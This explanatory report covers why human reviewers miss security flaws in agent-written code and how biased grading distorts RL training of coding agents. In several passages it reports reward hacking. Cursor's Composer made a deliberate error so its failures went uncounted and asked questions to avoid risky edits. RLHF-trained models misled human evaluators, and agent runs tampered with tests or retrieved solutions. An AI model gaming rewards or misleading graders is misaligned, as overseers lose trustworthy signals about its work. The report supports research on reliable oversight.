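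Of the 80 reviewers shown the SQL injection, 52 (65%) found it. Only 14 of the 66 shown the unchecked number (21%) found it, although handling the user's input safely fixes both flaws. Familiarity probably explains the difference, since SQL injection appears in textbooks and even in jokes, but about a third of the reviewers still missed it despite its being one of the best-known flaws in software.

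### Lack of knowledge and lack of attention

Engineers who miss a SQL injection vulnerability need training if they have never heard of the flaw, but a reminder if they know about it and were focused on readability. To distinguish these cases, Braz and colleagues told their reviewers that the code contained a vulnerability, without saying what it was, and let those who had missed it look again. Of the 28 who had missed the SQL injection, 13 now found it. Of the 52 who had missed the unchecked number, only seven did, and eight said they had mistaken an ordinary bug in the same code for the vulnerability.

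Inattention therefore seems to explain about half of the missed SQL injections but few of the missed numbers. This split is rough, because some reviewers might have found the flaw on a second reading even without the warning. They also knew from the warning that there was something to find, which a reviewer at work never knows.

A later experiment avoided both problems by giving different instructions to separate groups from the start. *Less is More* (Braz, Aeberhard and colleagues, 2022) had 150 people review 160 lines of Java that registered new users. The code had two flaws. When the database reported an error, the program wrote the user's email address and unencrypted password to a log file. It also protected stored passwords with MD5, an old method that attackers can break quickly. One group received no special instructions, and the other three were told to look for security problems.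 Of those three, one also received a general checklist with 22 items, and another received a short checklist tailored to this code.

| Instructions | Reviewers | Found the password in the log | Found MD5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 33 | 1 (3%) | 7 (21%) |
| Look for security problems | 41 | 19 (46%) | 25 (61%) |
| The same, with a general checklist | 35 | 16 (46%) | 20 (57%) |
| The same, with a tailored checklist | 41 | 19 (46%) | 28 (68%) |

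The instruction raised the detection rate across the two flaws from 12% to 54%, making detection about four and a half times as likely. The researchers describe reviewers with the instruction as eight times more likely to find a vulnerability, but that figure is an odds ratio. The checklists added no benefit that the researchers could distinguish from chance.

Reviewers' own explanations fit this pattern. Among those without instructions, people who missed the password in the log mostly said they had been concentrating on something else or had overlooked the line. One said, "I was optimizing for code structure/readability/architecture instead of security". The most common explanation for missing MD5 was a lack of knowledge. That also explains why reminding reviewers to look for security problems has limits. About four in ten of those who were looking for such problems still missed MD5.

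The only person who noticed the password in the log without a reminder worked at a bank that emails its staff warnings about logging sensitive data. Employers can evidently teach engineers to notice a particular flaw, and at a company that sends no such warnings, the whole staff may miss it. This is probably the case at many companies. According to *Software Security during Modern Code Review* (2022), most developers did not mention security until the researchers asked about it, and then said that they always considered it. Most of their companies provided no security training.

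### Why more reviewers may not help

Suppose each of a company's engineers catches 20% of security flaws. If every engineer has an independent one-in-five chance of noticing any given flaw, the chance that at least one of three notices it is

1 − 0.8³ = 0.488

If each reviewer has an independent 20% chance of catching any given flaw, three reviewers would together catch 49% of flaws. But if they all recognise the same 20% of flaws and miss the rest, adding more reviewers like them won't raise the total above 20%.

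To get the 49%, the company also has to act when only one engineer objects. Under a majority vote, at least two of the three would have to notice the same flaw, which happens only 10% of the time even when their judgments are independent.

The 2022 experiment shows that a company can need far fewer reviewers if it changes what they look for. Among three people picked at random from the group without instructions, there was a 51% chance that at least one would find MD5. One person with the instruction had a 61% chance. For the password in the log, it would take about 20 people without the instruction to match one person with it, though that number is very rough because it depends on the single reviewer from the bank. The participants also came from many workplaces, and colleagues who had the same training, or the same lack of it, would probably add less to one another's reviews.

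### What AI changes

In *Do Users Write More Insecure Code with AI Assistants?* (2022), Perry, Srivastava and colleagues gave people security-related programming tasks. Those with an AI assistant wrote less secure code than those without one, and were more likely to believe their code was secure. The harm may have depended on the task. *Using AI Assistants in Software Development* (2024) compares this result with an experiment by Sandoval and colleagues, in which people writing C code with an assistant made only 10% more security bugs than those without one. Both experiments used assistants far weaker than today's agents, so the rates are out of date. The finding about confidence is harder to dismiss, because a grader who trusts code because it looks professional has no reason to search it for flaws.

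More recent figures for AI-written code vary widely because they measure different things. *Securing AI-Generated Code* (2026) cites one study in which 45% of AI models' code samples failed security tests, and another in which only 12.1% of 7,703 GitHub files attributed to AI tools had a detectable weakness. Security tests use tasks where a flaw is likely, while the GitHub files included plenty of code with little opportunity for one. The 12.1% figure also excludes any weaknesses the researchers' methods could not detect.

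For training, the most useful measurements distinguish code that works from code that is also secure. *Is Vibe Coding Safe?* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) introduces SusVibes, a benchmark built from 186 features in real open-source projects. A human programmer had originally written each feature with a vulnerability, which the project later fixed. The researchers removed each feature, asked an agent to write it again, and tested the result separately for function and security. With Claude 4 Sonnet, the best agent wrote working code for 57% of the tasks, but the code was also secure for only 11.8% of the tasks, so 79% of its working solutions were vulnerable.

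In one task, the agent had to write the function that checks passwords in Django, a popular framework for building websites. Its version returned immediately if an account had no usable password, whereas the secure version runs a fake check that takes about as long as a real one. An attacker could time the replies to work out which usernames exist. A reviewer unaware of this attack might well prefer the agent's version, since it skips work that looks unnecessary.

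Luca Compagna of Endor Labs, which sells security software, has tested newer agents on SusVibes tasks. *Fable 5.1 takes the top spot* (Compagna, 2026) compares three Claude models, and Compagna (2026) published results for two OpenAI models a few days later. The prompt asked each agent to follow good security practice, and solutions copied or remembered from the original fix did not count.

| Model | Working code | Working and secure | Share of working code that was vulnerable |
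|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.0 | 60.3% | 19.6% | 67% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 73.7% | 32.4% | 56% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 87.2% | 37.4% | 57% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 67.6% | 20.1% | 70% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 82.1% | 34.1% | 58% |

A larger share of the newer models' working code was secure, but these models also solved more tasks, so reviewers had more vulnerable code to catch. In 100 tasks, Fable 5.0 produced about 41 solutions that worked but were vulnerable, and Fable 5.1 produced about 50. When agents were weaker, functional tests rejected many vulnerable patches because the code did not work. Now more vulnerable patches pass the tests and reach the engineers.

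These rates don't apply to everyday programming or show that agents are worse than people, because Zhao's team chose only features that a human had already got wrong. The original programmers would score zero by the same measure. The selection also makes SusVibes a good collection of security flaws that people miss, since every one of them got into a real project.

### Flaws that fit the surrounding code

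Agents also copy vulnerabilities from the code around them. In *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases*, Sun, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026) selected 20 places in five C and C++ projects where a programmer had once made a memory error, such as failing to check that data fits in the space reserved for it. They deleted the code at each place and asked agents to rewrite it in two versions of the project, one where similar code elsewhere included the necessary safety check and one where it did not.

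GPT-5.6 Sol avoided the known flaw in 91% of its attempts when the similar code was safe, but in only 42% when it was unsafe. Across five agents, the average drop was 35 percentage points. Telling the agents to follow the project's style made the drop larger for all five. When the researchers then asked the agents to explain vulnerable code, three of them said in about three-quarters of cases that they had followed similar code with the same kind of flaw.

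The effect will usually be smaller, because the researchers picked places with a close example to copy. In a second experiment, agents wrote new web applications next to finished ones that they did not need to read. Vulnerable finished applications lowered the share of new applications that were correct and secure by an average of 3.4 percentage points, compared with having no finished applications nearby.

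Flaws that the agent copies from existing code are particularly hard for in-house engineers to notice. Reviewers value code that follows the project's conventions, and a copied flaw follows them exactly. If the reviewer wrote the original, or approved it years ago, the agent's version will look right to her. A rubric that gives points for consistency with existing code could reward the agent for copying the flaw.

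A reminder helps agents as well as people. When Sun and colleagues added one sentence asking for good security practice, all five agents did better. But even with the reminder, GPT-5.6 Sol avoided the flaw in 100% of attempts in the safe projects and only 68% in the others. Naming the type of vulnerability may not be enough either. When Zhao and colleagues told Claude 4 Sonnet which type to avoid in each task, the share of working and secure solutions rose only from 11.8% to 15.1%.

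### Whether reviews have become less careful

Engineers who get used to agents might also start to approve code more easily. Awan (2026), in *Does Working with AI Agents Change How Developers Code, Test, and Review?*, looked for this in the records of 669 developers across 103 code repositories, before and after agents began contributing there. Reviews became faster, less detailed and more permissive, but they changed in the same way among 228 developers in repositories with no agent activity, so Awan attributes the change to wider trends in software development. The clearest effect of the agents was to make pull request descriptions 77% longer. Developers also tested their code a little more.

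This is reasonable evidence against blaming the agents in a particular repository. It is weaker evidence that AI played no part in the trend, because developers in the comparison group may have used AI tools that don't appear in the records. The result may also depend on which projects Awan included. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026) notes that studies using the same data set have reached opposite conclusions about how often projects accept agents' work and how much review it needs. Chen and Stratton found that reviews inside companies took longer and produced more comments after the companies adopted agents.

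For a company that trains on old code reviews, the trend matters more than its cause. If its reviewers have become more permissive, an approval from this year is weaker evidence of good code than one from five years ago, unless the code has improved. The company should check for this trend before it gives all its approvals equal weight.

### Reminders and specialists

The easiest remedy is to tell engineers in the rubric to look for security problems. The 2022 experiment supports this well, but only for a single review. An engineer who reads the same instruction above every patch for six months may stop noticing it, and nobody in these studies graded for that long. Subtler methods look less promising. In another experiment, priming 124 freelance developers to think of themselves in one of three roles before they reviewed code made no significant difference.

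A separate security score would probably work better than including security in a general grade, because the engineer would have to answer a question about security each time. She should be able to answer "I don't know". Otherwise, an engineer who has never heard of a timing attack has to call the Django code safe, and the company will record her guess as a judgement.

A company needs reviewers who can recognise the flaws its engineers don't. While designing the 2022 experiment, Braz and colleagues gave the code to two security engineers, and each found both flaws before reading the checklist. This is encouraging but thin evidence, since there were only two engineers and they knew the review was about security. Given the 2013 result, a company shouldn't assume that any experienced developer will do as well.

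Specialists are also too scarce to read everything. Haynes (2026), in *Better models are making agent patch review more expensive, not less*, estimates the cost of review from Endor Labs' own tests. Each secure fix from Fable 5.1 cost about $10, but review would have taken about $7,800 worth of people's time, because someone has to read every patch to find out which are secure. Endor Labs has an interest in making review look expensive, but the reasoning applies to any company whose agent writes code faster than its specialists can read it.

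A company could send specialists only the patches that handle passwords, payments or user input. This would save a lot of reading, but someone first has to recognise which patches are risky, and few people would suspect a line that writes an error to a log.

Specialists can do more by writing tests. The training program can run a test that types `admin' --` into the login page on every attempt at that task, without the specialist who wrote it having to read the code. Many such attacks are reusable. Sun and colleagues collected one set of attacks to check whether applications could be tricked into opening files outside their own folder, and adapted it to every task where the flaw was possible. They also inspected the code whenever a revised test reported a vulnerability, and planted vulnerabilities to check tests that had never reported one.

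Security tests, like functional tests, can unfairly reject a solution that differs from the expected one but is equally secure. Zhao and colleagues took their tests from projects' own security fixes, then had people check each test and rewrite any with this problem. Passing a test shows only that one attack failed, but a company can keep adding attacks, and each one will catch the flaw it targets in every later version of the agent.

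### Scanners

Automated scanners can also catch flaws that people miss. Static scanners search the code for known dangerous patterns, while others attack the running program from outside. In a comparison of four techniques on an open-source medical records system, static scanning found more vulnerabilities than either automated attacks or two kinds of manual testing. This count gives trivial and disastrous flaws equal weight, so it doesn't show that static scanning was the most valuable of the four.

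A scanner is good at catching the flaw in the login example, because a program can trace text from a visitor into a database command. Unlike an engineer, it won't miss the flaw because it is tired or concentrating on readability. But it can't detect that −5 is an impossible number of days of leave unless someone has given it the rule. Scanners also report problems in safe code, for instance when another part of the program has already checked the input.

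The main advantage of a scanner over another engineer is that it misses different flaws. If a scanner reliably catches database commands built by joining strings, and an engineer concentrates on whether the holiday rules make sense, together they cover more than two engineers with the same training. A company can measure this by planting known flaws in old code and counting those that only the scanner finds and those that only the engineers find.

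If a scanner's results become part of the reward, the agent may learn to write code that the scanner doesn't flag, whether or not the code is secure. Checking the code with a second scanner that isn't used in training would help the company notice this.

### AI reviewers

An AI model can review code for flaws that don't fit a fixed pattern. OpenAI trained an early one, CriticGPT, to help people grade code written by ChatGPT. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny et al., 2024) reported that, for code with naturally occurring errors, people preferred the model's critiques to human ones in 63% of cases. The model also caught more bugs than contractors paid to review the code, and it found hundreds of errors in ChatGPT training data that human graders had rated "flawless".

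CriticGPT also reported bugs that did not exist. Contractors working with it caught about as many bugs as the model did alone and invented fewer, so they were useful mainly for rejecting false alarms. OpenAI measured bugs in general and compared the model with contractors, so the results don't show how it would compare with a company's own security engineers.

Current models can recognise many vulnerabilities when asked. After agents had written vulnerable code in the C and C++ projects, Sun and colleagues asked three of them to review it for bugs. Claude Opus 5.5 identified the specific flaw in 64% of cases, GLM 5.3 in 70% and GPT-6 Astra in 76%. Without that request, Opus 5.5 warned about the flaw in its final message in only 12% of cases, and the other two never did. The human reviewers in the 2022 experiment also often had the relevant knowledge but did not use it until someone told them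 to look.

A company could therefore add a separate review step after the agent finishes. The agents still missed a quarter to a third of flaws, which is worrying because the writer and the reviewer were the same model and had the same blind spot. A different model might catch some of these flaws, though two models trained on much of the same public code may also share gaps. General-purpose AI reviewers may not focus on security at all. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* cites research in which AI reviewers' comments on agents' pull requests focused more on style than on deeper problems.

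Sun's team asked only about code already known to be vulnerable, so its figures don't measure false alarms, which matter a great deal when most code is safe. Suppose 100 of 1,000 patches are vulnerable, and an AI reviewer flags 70% of those and 10% of the safe ones. It will flag 70 vulnerable patches and 90 safe ones. If the company used the flags directly as a penalty, more than half of the penalties would fall on safe code.

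If security engineers checked the 160 flagged patches instead, they could confirm up to 70 of the 100 vulnerabilities while reading less than a sixth of the code. The other 30 would remain among the 840 patches the model passed, so the engineers should also read a random sample of those. They should record their own verdict on each sampled patch before they see the model's, since an engineer who knows that the model found nothing is likely to look less carefully.

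## How reviewers' errors change what the agent learns

How much grading errors harm training depends less on how often engineers are wrong than on whether their errors are biased in the same direction. Random errors mostly slow the agent's learning, but a small error that most engineers share can make an occasional flaw in the agent's work a regular one.

### Mistakes that fall at random

Suppose engineers compare two patches for the same task, one sound and one flawed, and an attentive engineer prefers the sound patch 90% of the time. These engineers are tired, though, and a random 20% of their labels come out the wrong way round. The sound patch then wins 74% of the comparisons:

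0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.74

Under the Bradley–Terry formula, the difference in reward between two patches is the natural logarithm of the odds that a reviewer prefers one to the other. The sound patch leads by ln(0.9 / 0.1), or 2.20, without the mistakes and by ln(0.74 / 0.26), or 1.05, with them. The mistakes remove more than half of the lead, but the sound patch still gets the higher reward.

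Random mistakes don't change which of two options the labels favor on average, as long as fewer than half the labels are wrong. If a share e of the labels are flipped at random, a true preference of p shows up as e + (1 − 2e)p, which is above one half whenever p is.

### A flaw that the graders can't see

Now suppose the graders don't know about the flaw, as with the timing attack on Django's password check. They prefer the flawed patch 60% of the time because it is shorter. The lead is then ln(0.6 / 0.4), or 0.41, in favour of the flawed patch.

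That is less than half the lead that remained after the random mistakes, but it favours the flawed patch. More labels from the same engineers therefore make a majority for the flawed patch more likely. The table shows the probability of such a majority, assuming the engineers choose independently.

| Number of labels | Random mistakes | Shared blind spot |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 26% | 60% |
| 11 | 4% | 75% |
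| 101 | under 0.001% | 98% |

The arithmetic is the same whatever makes the errors lean one way, whether ignorance, a house habit or deliberate misreporting.

Labels from people who know the flaw do help. Suppose specialists supply a share s of the labels and prefer the sound patch 90% of the time. The sound patch then wins

0.9s + 0.4(1 − s) = 0.4 + 0.5s

of the comparisons, which is more than half once s exceeds 20%. In this example, the company could correct the direction of the reward by having specialists label just over a fifth of the comparisons.

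### How training magnifies a small lead

A lead of 0.41 sounds too small to matter, since it means only that six engineers in ten prefer one patch. But training can turn a slight preference into a near-certainty. Developers often add a penalty for drifting away from the starting model, and its strength is a number called β. The best trade-off between reward and penalty follows a standard rule:

new probability ∝ starting probability × exp(reward / β)

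The symbol ∝ means the results still have to be scaled to add up to 1. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) describes this reweighting as an idealised form of reinforcement learning with a drift penalty.

Suppose 30% of the agent's patches have the flaw before training, and β is 0.1. The odds of a flawed patch start at 0.3 / 0.7, or about 0.43. The rule multiplies them by exp(0.41 / 0.1), or about 58, which raises them to about 25 to 1. After training, about 96% of the agent's patches have the flaw.

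| Share of flawed patches after training, from 30% | β = 1 | β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Random mistakes | 13% | 0.001% |
| Shared blind spot | 39% | 96% |

A larger β limits the damage from the blind spot, but it also limits what the agent learns from correct judgements, because the penalty applies equally to all drift. Having specialists supply more of the labels works better. With β at 0.1, the flawed share ends at 76% if specialists supply 10% of the labels, and at 5% if they supply 30%.

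### What the rule leaves out

The 96% figure illustrates a mechanism and is not a forecast. The rule describes where training would settle if it ran to completion, but real runs usually stop earlier. It also assumes that the reward model reproduces the engineers' preferences exactly and that those preferences stay the same as the code the agent writes changes. The value of β means little on its own, because doubling every reward has the same effect as halving β.

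The example's biggest simplification is that the agent can write only two patches. Its graders like short code and have no opinion about the flaw, so a real reward model would learn to favour short patches in general, including those without the flaw. The flaw would therefore spread only to the extent that it accompanies something graders like. Where the safe patch is nearly as short as the flawed one, training would favour the flaw much less than in the example.

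The rule also multiplies a starting probability, so this reward won't introduce a flaw that the agent never writes. But the flaws that reviewers miss are often ones that agents already write.

### Experiments with faulty checkers

In *Checking the Checkers*, Gupta and Joshi (2026) reviewed 58 studies of errors in automatic rewards, such as tests and model judges. They conclude that the structure of errors matters more than their rate, and that the worst errors are wrong acceptances that the model can learn to trigger.

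For a checker that passes or fails each attempt, the counterpart of the reward gap is

J = 1 − (share of bad work accepted) − (share of good work rejected)

If a checker accepts 30% of bad patches and rejects 20% of good ones, good patches receive an average reward of 0.8 and bad ones 0.3. The difference, J, is 0.5. *Rate or Fate?* (2026) added random errors to the rewards for programming tasks. As its theory predicted, models improved when J was above zero and got worse when it was below.

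In a training run of limited length, random errors can lower the final score, although the theory implies that they only delay learning. According to Gupta and Joshi, models in those experiments scored 20.8 with clean rewards. When J was 0.3, they scored 16.0 if most errors were wrong rejections and 14.6 if most were wrong acceptances. Models also differ in how many errors they tolerate. One Qwen model scored 76% on a mathematics benchmark when trained without errors and 72% when the rewards were reversed for 40% of the questions. A Llama model collapsed when 30% were reversed.

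*Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026) compared random and systematic checking errors on arithmetic problems, where the right answer could always be computed. In two tests, the checker accepted any response containing a particular word, even if the answer was wrong. When the word was "Certainly", the model's accuracy stalled at 64%, compared with 86% under a perfect checker. When it was "python", accuracy fell below 1%. Responses with "Certainly" usually contained ordinary reasoning, so rewarding them did limited harm, but responses with "python" tended to contain made-up program output in place of a calculation.

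The checker's error rate did not predict how well the model learned. One checker accepted wrong answers close to the right one on either side, and the model's progress stalled. Another accepted near misses on only one side, so it made fewer errors at the start, yet the model trained with it did worse. The one-sided errors probably pushed every answer in the same direction.

Egashira and colleagues also used a perfect checker for some training steps. Using it on one step in ten was enough to rescue most of the stalled runs, but preventing a collapse required it on every second step. The experiments used small models doing arithmetic, so these proportions won't carry over to coding agents. But the result suggests that occasional expert review can make up for a mild shared bias more easily than for one that directly rewards bad work.

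### When the score rises and the quality falls

Over-optimisation happens when an agent trains so hard on an imperfect reward that its score keeps rising while the real quality of its work falls. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) reports the classic measurements of this effect. Human labels were too expensive for the experiment, so a large reward model replaced the human labellers and labelled 100,000 pairs of text answers. Smaller reward models were trained on these labels, and a language model was then trained on the smaller models' scores. Those scores kept rising, but the large model's scores for the same answers peaked and then fell.

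The researchers measured the language model's drift from its starting point by d, the square root of a standard statistical distance called KL divergence. For a model that writes several answers and keeps the one with the highest score, the true quality followed

R = d(a − b·d)

where a and b depend on the reward model. If a is 1 and b is 0.2, quality peaks at 1.25 when d is 2.5, and is back at zero when d is 5. Under reinforcement learning, the logarithm of d replaces the second d, so the decline is slower.

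Gao and colleagues think the decline came mainly from answers unlike any that the reward model had learned from. For example, if longer answers were better in all the training data, a reward model may give a high score to an absurdly long one. Random noise doesn't explain the decline. They show that if the score were true quality plus independent, well-behaved noise, quality would keep rising with the score, only more slowly. If quality and noise varied equally, each extra point of score would bring half a point of quality.

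The drift penalty had about the same effect as stopping early. It limited the decline but did not improve quality for a given amount of drift. More labels did help. Aouad and colleagues repeated the set-up with newer models and found that the best achievable gain grows with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons. In the simplest form of that law, going from 10,000 to 100,000 comparisons raises the gain by only about 12%. The trend persisted when random noise changed a third of the labels.

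Both studies treat the large model's labels as the truth, so the labels have no blind spots by design. In a company, engineers replace the large model, which adds a second gap, between what they prefer and what is good. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their results don't capture this gap. In the 60% example, the reward model could predict the engineers' preferences perfectly while the code got worse from the first step, and no comparison with the engineers' own opinions would reveal the decline. A drift limit may not prevent it either. Going from 30% to 96% flawed patches corresponds to a KL divergence of about 1.0, roughly the same as writing six attempts and keeping the best, whereas the experiments went up to about 10.

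Gao and colleagues recommend collecting fresh labels as the agent changes. This corrects a reward model that has stopped matching the engineers' judgments, but it doesn't correct the engineers' own errors. A company also can't avoid over-optimisation just by leaving out the reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found the same rise and fall in methods that train directly on people's preferences, and correcting for length didn't eliminate it. The Qwen Team's choice to train directly on engineers' reactions may therefore have reduced the problem without removing it.

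### When people judge the trained model

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested what happens when people judge a model trained on something close to their approval. For code, the researchers had too few human verdicts to build a reward model. Evaluators in a pilot study had mostly checked programs by running two or three simple tests, so the researchers rewarded the model for passing the two simplest tests of each problem. This reward's correlation with the evaluators' verdicts was 0.59, almost as high as the 0.63 between evaluators.

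Ten students with Python experience then judged programs the model had written before and after the training. They had ten minutes for each program and weren't told which version wrote it. They approved the trained model's programs 14 percentage points more often, although the share of correct programs hardly changed. On problems that both versions got wrong, the students accepted 29.6% of the original model's programs and 47.9% of the trained model's. They had spent slightly more time on the trained model's programs, so lack of effort doesn't explain the difference.

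The trained model's wrong programs were harder to follow and had fewer of the errors that people usually look for. This can happen without any intention to mislead, because simple checks removed the errors they could find and left the rest. When the researchers trained a model on the full set of tests instead, its programs became more correct, and people mistook its wrong ones for correct ones far less often.

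The result for code is indirect, because no human verdict went into the reward. The same study's question-answering experiments used reward models built from human judgements. When the reward model was trained on chatbot users' votes, acceptance of wrong answers rose from 46.7% to 70.2%. The models were small and are now old, and professional engineers with more time might catch more. But the study is good evidence that a company shouldn't measure an agent's progress with the same kind of review that trained it. To find out whether the code has improved when graders' approval rises, the company needs a different check, such as tests the agent never trained on.

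### Why picking the best attempt is not enough

A company could test a reward model by having it pick the best of many attempts and counting how often it picks correctly. *SWE-RM* found that this test can be badly misleading. Two of its reward models improved a coding agent's results by almost the same amount, 4.7% and 4.5%, when used to pick the agent's best attempt. But when they were used as rewards in training, one produced steady improvement and the other made the training collapse.

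Picking the best attempt depends only on which one scores highest, but training uses all the scores. Suppose two correct attempts score 0.9 and 0.2, and two incorrect ones score 0.6 and 0.5. The highest-scoring attempt is correct, but the average score is 0.55, so training pushes the agent away from the correct attempt that scored 0.2 and slightly towards the incorrect one that scored 0.6.

The researchers propose two further measures. The first is how often a correct attempt scores higher than an incorrect one, across all such pairs. The model that caused the collapse scored almost 10 percentage points lower on this than the other model. The second is calibration, or how closely scores match real success rates. If a model is well calibrated, about 90% of the attempts it scores 0.9 are correct. The other model was three times better calibrated. The two models had learned from different mixtures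 of data and differed on both measures, so the comparison can't show which measure mattered more.

The final model improved training even though it put the incorrect attempt first in more than a fifth of pairs. This result fits the arithmetic for random mistakes, although the researchers didn't check whether the model's errors were random.

Accuracy and calibration are only as useful as the labels they are measured against. *SWE-RM* used test results as labels, so its reward model learned to predict which attempts pass. A reward model trained on engineers' choices would instead learn to predict which attempts engineers choose. In the 60% example, a perfectly calibrated reward model would correctly assign a 60% probability to engineers preferring the flawed patch, and training on that reward would still teach the agent to write it.

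### Training on live feedback

Cursor now trains its Composer agent on live use, as it already did with its edit suggestions. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, March 2026) describes the method. Cursor deploys a version of the model, turns users' reactions into rewards, updates the model, and checks the result on its benchmarks before releasing it. The cycle takes about five hours. In a comparison on live users, the agent's edits survived in users' code 2.28% more often and dissatisfied replies fell by 3.13%. Cursor doesn't give margins of error for these small gains.

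The model also learned to avoid penalties without doing better work. At first, the training process discarded attempts that contained one kind of technical error. The model began making this error on tasks it was likely to fail, so those failures never counted against it. Cursor fixed this by counting such attempts as failures. Later, the model put off risky edits by asking the user questions, because it couldn't lose reward for code it hadn't written. Some of those questions were useful, but the share of responses with an edit would have kept falling if Cursor hadn't changed the reward.

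Jackson and colleagues argue that an agent is less likely to get away with shortcuts in live use than in a simulation, because real users want their work done. This is plausible for shortcuts that waste users' time. But Cursor noticed the falling edit rate through its own monitoring, even though the reward already came from users' reactions.

Live feedback is even less effective against blind spots. Composer's users usually react within an hour, and a password check that is vulnerable to a timing attack won't cause them any visible problem in that time. The user keeps the edit, so the training process records it as a success. A company that used its own engineers' daily reactions in the same way would have the same problem, and collecting more reactions would not solve it.

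### Whether tests catch what reviewers miss

Developers rarely train on opinion alone, and a test that exercises the flaw would reject the flawed patch whatever the graders thought of it. Suppose the company adds 1 point to the engineers' reward when a patch passes the tests. The flawed patch fails, so the sound one leads by 1 − 0.41, or 0.59. With β at 0.1, the flawed share falls from 30% to about 0.1%.

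If no test exercises the flaw, both patches earn the point, the flawed patch keeps its lead of 0.41, and its share still rises to 96%. Adding the engineers' judgement can make the agent worse when the engineers and the tests miss the same flaw. Training on the tests alone would have given both patches the same reward, so the flawed share would have stayed near 30%.

Some evidence suggests that a gap in the tests does little harm by itself. Gupta and Joshi describe a study of small programming problems whose original tests accepted about 15% of samples that stricter tests rejected, though only about half of those accepted samples were wrong. Training on the original tests inflated the model's training score but didn't change its accuracy on other problems. Wrong solutions that passed the tests didn't become more common over 800 steps, apparently because the model had no way to produce more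 of them.

Training does steer the agent towards other gaps. In the training data for *The Verification Horizon*, 60% of all runs passed the tests. The pass rate was 72% for runs that had retrieved the finished solution and 47% for runs that had tampered with the tests. A pass/fail reward would therefore tend to encourage retrieving the solution and discourage tampering. Cursor trained Composer 2.5 on tasks such as rebuilding a deleted feature, with the project's own tests as the reward, and also reported unexpected shortcuts as the model became more capable.

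*SWE-RM* reports the best result for combining tests with another judgement. Its reward model gave each finished attempt a score from 0 to 1, and passing the tests added a full point, so a failing attempt could never outscore a passing one. The resulting agent solved 54.8% of SWE-bench Verified, compared with 51.8% for one trained on tests alone, and gained between 1.5 and 2.5 points on four other benchmarks. However, the reward model had itself learned from test results, so although it could distinguish between attempts that the tests treated alike, its labels did not identify flaws that the tests never exercised. The gain supports combining signals, but is little evidence of whether engineers' opinions would help in the same way.

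Combining tests with engineers' grades works best when the two miss different problems, which is least likely when the same engineers supply both. An engineer who has never heard of timing attacks won't write a test for one or object to vulnerable code when she reads it. A company should therefore have people whose expertise differs from the graders' write the tests.

Tests may still be enough even if they catch the flaw in only some tasks. If the agent can't tell which tasks those are, it learns to write whichever kind of patch scores higher on average, which is the sound one once the tests catch the flaw in more than 41% of tasks. If it can tell, it may learn to avoid the flaw only where a test would catch it. To look for this problem before training, a company can pair patches that have known flaws with their corrected versions and count how many flawed patches both pass the tests and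 win the engineers' comparison.

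## Conflicts of interest when staff grade their own company's agent

A conflict of interest is a stake in the outcome that can bias a grader's judgement, even if she is unaware of it and means to be fair. Employees gain when their company's agent looks good, and grading code leaves them room for discretion. Because colleagues share this stake, it could bias all of a company's graders in the same direction, and adding more of them wouldn't cancel the bias.

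### How a stake could affect a grade

Employees who own shares gain when the agent does well, and at Meta those shares can be worth hundreds of thousands of dollars. Others may hope for a bonus or for the approval of the managers who built the agent. Pride matters too, because people tend to overvalue what they helped to make. In experiments on this "IKEA effect," people who had assembled a plain storage box offered more for it than people who received one ready-made. An engineer who spent months writing training tasks may also overvalue the agent trained on them, although her part in making it was much smaller.

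An engineer grading her own company's agent has little discretion in judging whether a program runs. But engineers barely agree on whether code is readable or robust, so a generous answer to those questions will seem as reasonable as a strict one.

Evidence that a stake in the outcome biases honest judgement comes from psychology. *Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias* (Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman, 2010) compared people's public statements with their private judgements. An affiliation with an interested party easily swayed both, even when people had a clear incentive to be objective. Because the public and private answers matched, the researchers concluded that people believed their own biased assessments. If engineers behave the same way, a bonus for accurate grades won't remove the bias. Neither will anonymity, which only helps people who are hiding their real opinion.

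*Conflicts of Interest and the Case of Auditor Independence* (Moore, Tetlock and colleagues, 2006) applies a similar idea to the accounting firms involved in a series of US financial scandals. It argues that professionals are often unaware of how much a conflict of interest has compromised them. One explanation is that self-interest works quickly and unconsciously, while professional duty takes deliberate effort, so people can't easily notice the bias and correct for it. The research did not involve engineers grading code, so the size of the effect there is unknown.

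As with a shared blind spot, adding engineers to the panel doesn't remove this bias. If every engineer scores the agent half a point too high because she works for the company, a larger panel averages out the random errors, but the scores still average half a point too high.

### Why training comparisons offer little to gain

Even if all four steps are right, the conflict may do little harm in training. An engineer who compares two unlabelled attempts can't make her company look better by choosing one of them, because the company's agent wrote both. If she owns shares, she profits when the agent really improves, which gives her a reason to pick the better attempt. She also has a reason if she uses the agent every day and has to fix its mistakes.

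An engineer also has very little money at stake in each verdict. Suppose she owns $1 million in shares and a training run raises the company's value by 1%, which earns her $10,000. If the run uses 80,000 verdicts, each is worth about 12 cents to her.

Even when an engineer scores attempts instead of choosing between them, generosity toward all of them often cancels out because the training program subtracts the average score. If four attempts deserve 5, 5, 7 and 7 and she adds a point to each, the average rises from 6 to 7, so the scores after subtraction are still −1, −1, +1 and +1.

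Generous grading does harm when the grade is pass or fail. Suppose four attempts deserve scores of 4, 5, 6 and 8, and the pass mark is 7. Only the best one passes, so training favours it over the other three. If the engineer is fond of the agent and so passes anything above 4, three attempts pass, and training rewards the two mediocre ones as much as the good one.

An engineer can also have a personal stake in one of the attempts she is comparing. If that attempt uses a library her team maintains, choosing it promotes her team's work. The company can avoid this problem by giving the comparison to someone from another team.

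### Where a stake matters more

The conflict is more serious when staff judge how good the agent is overall. If they rate a new version 7.5 out of 10, their fondness for it is part of that score. Comparisons with a rival's agent are even more prone to bias, because staff are generous only to their own company's agent.

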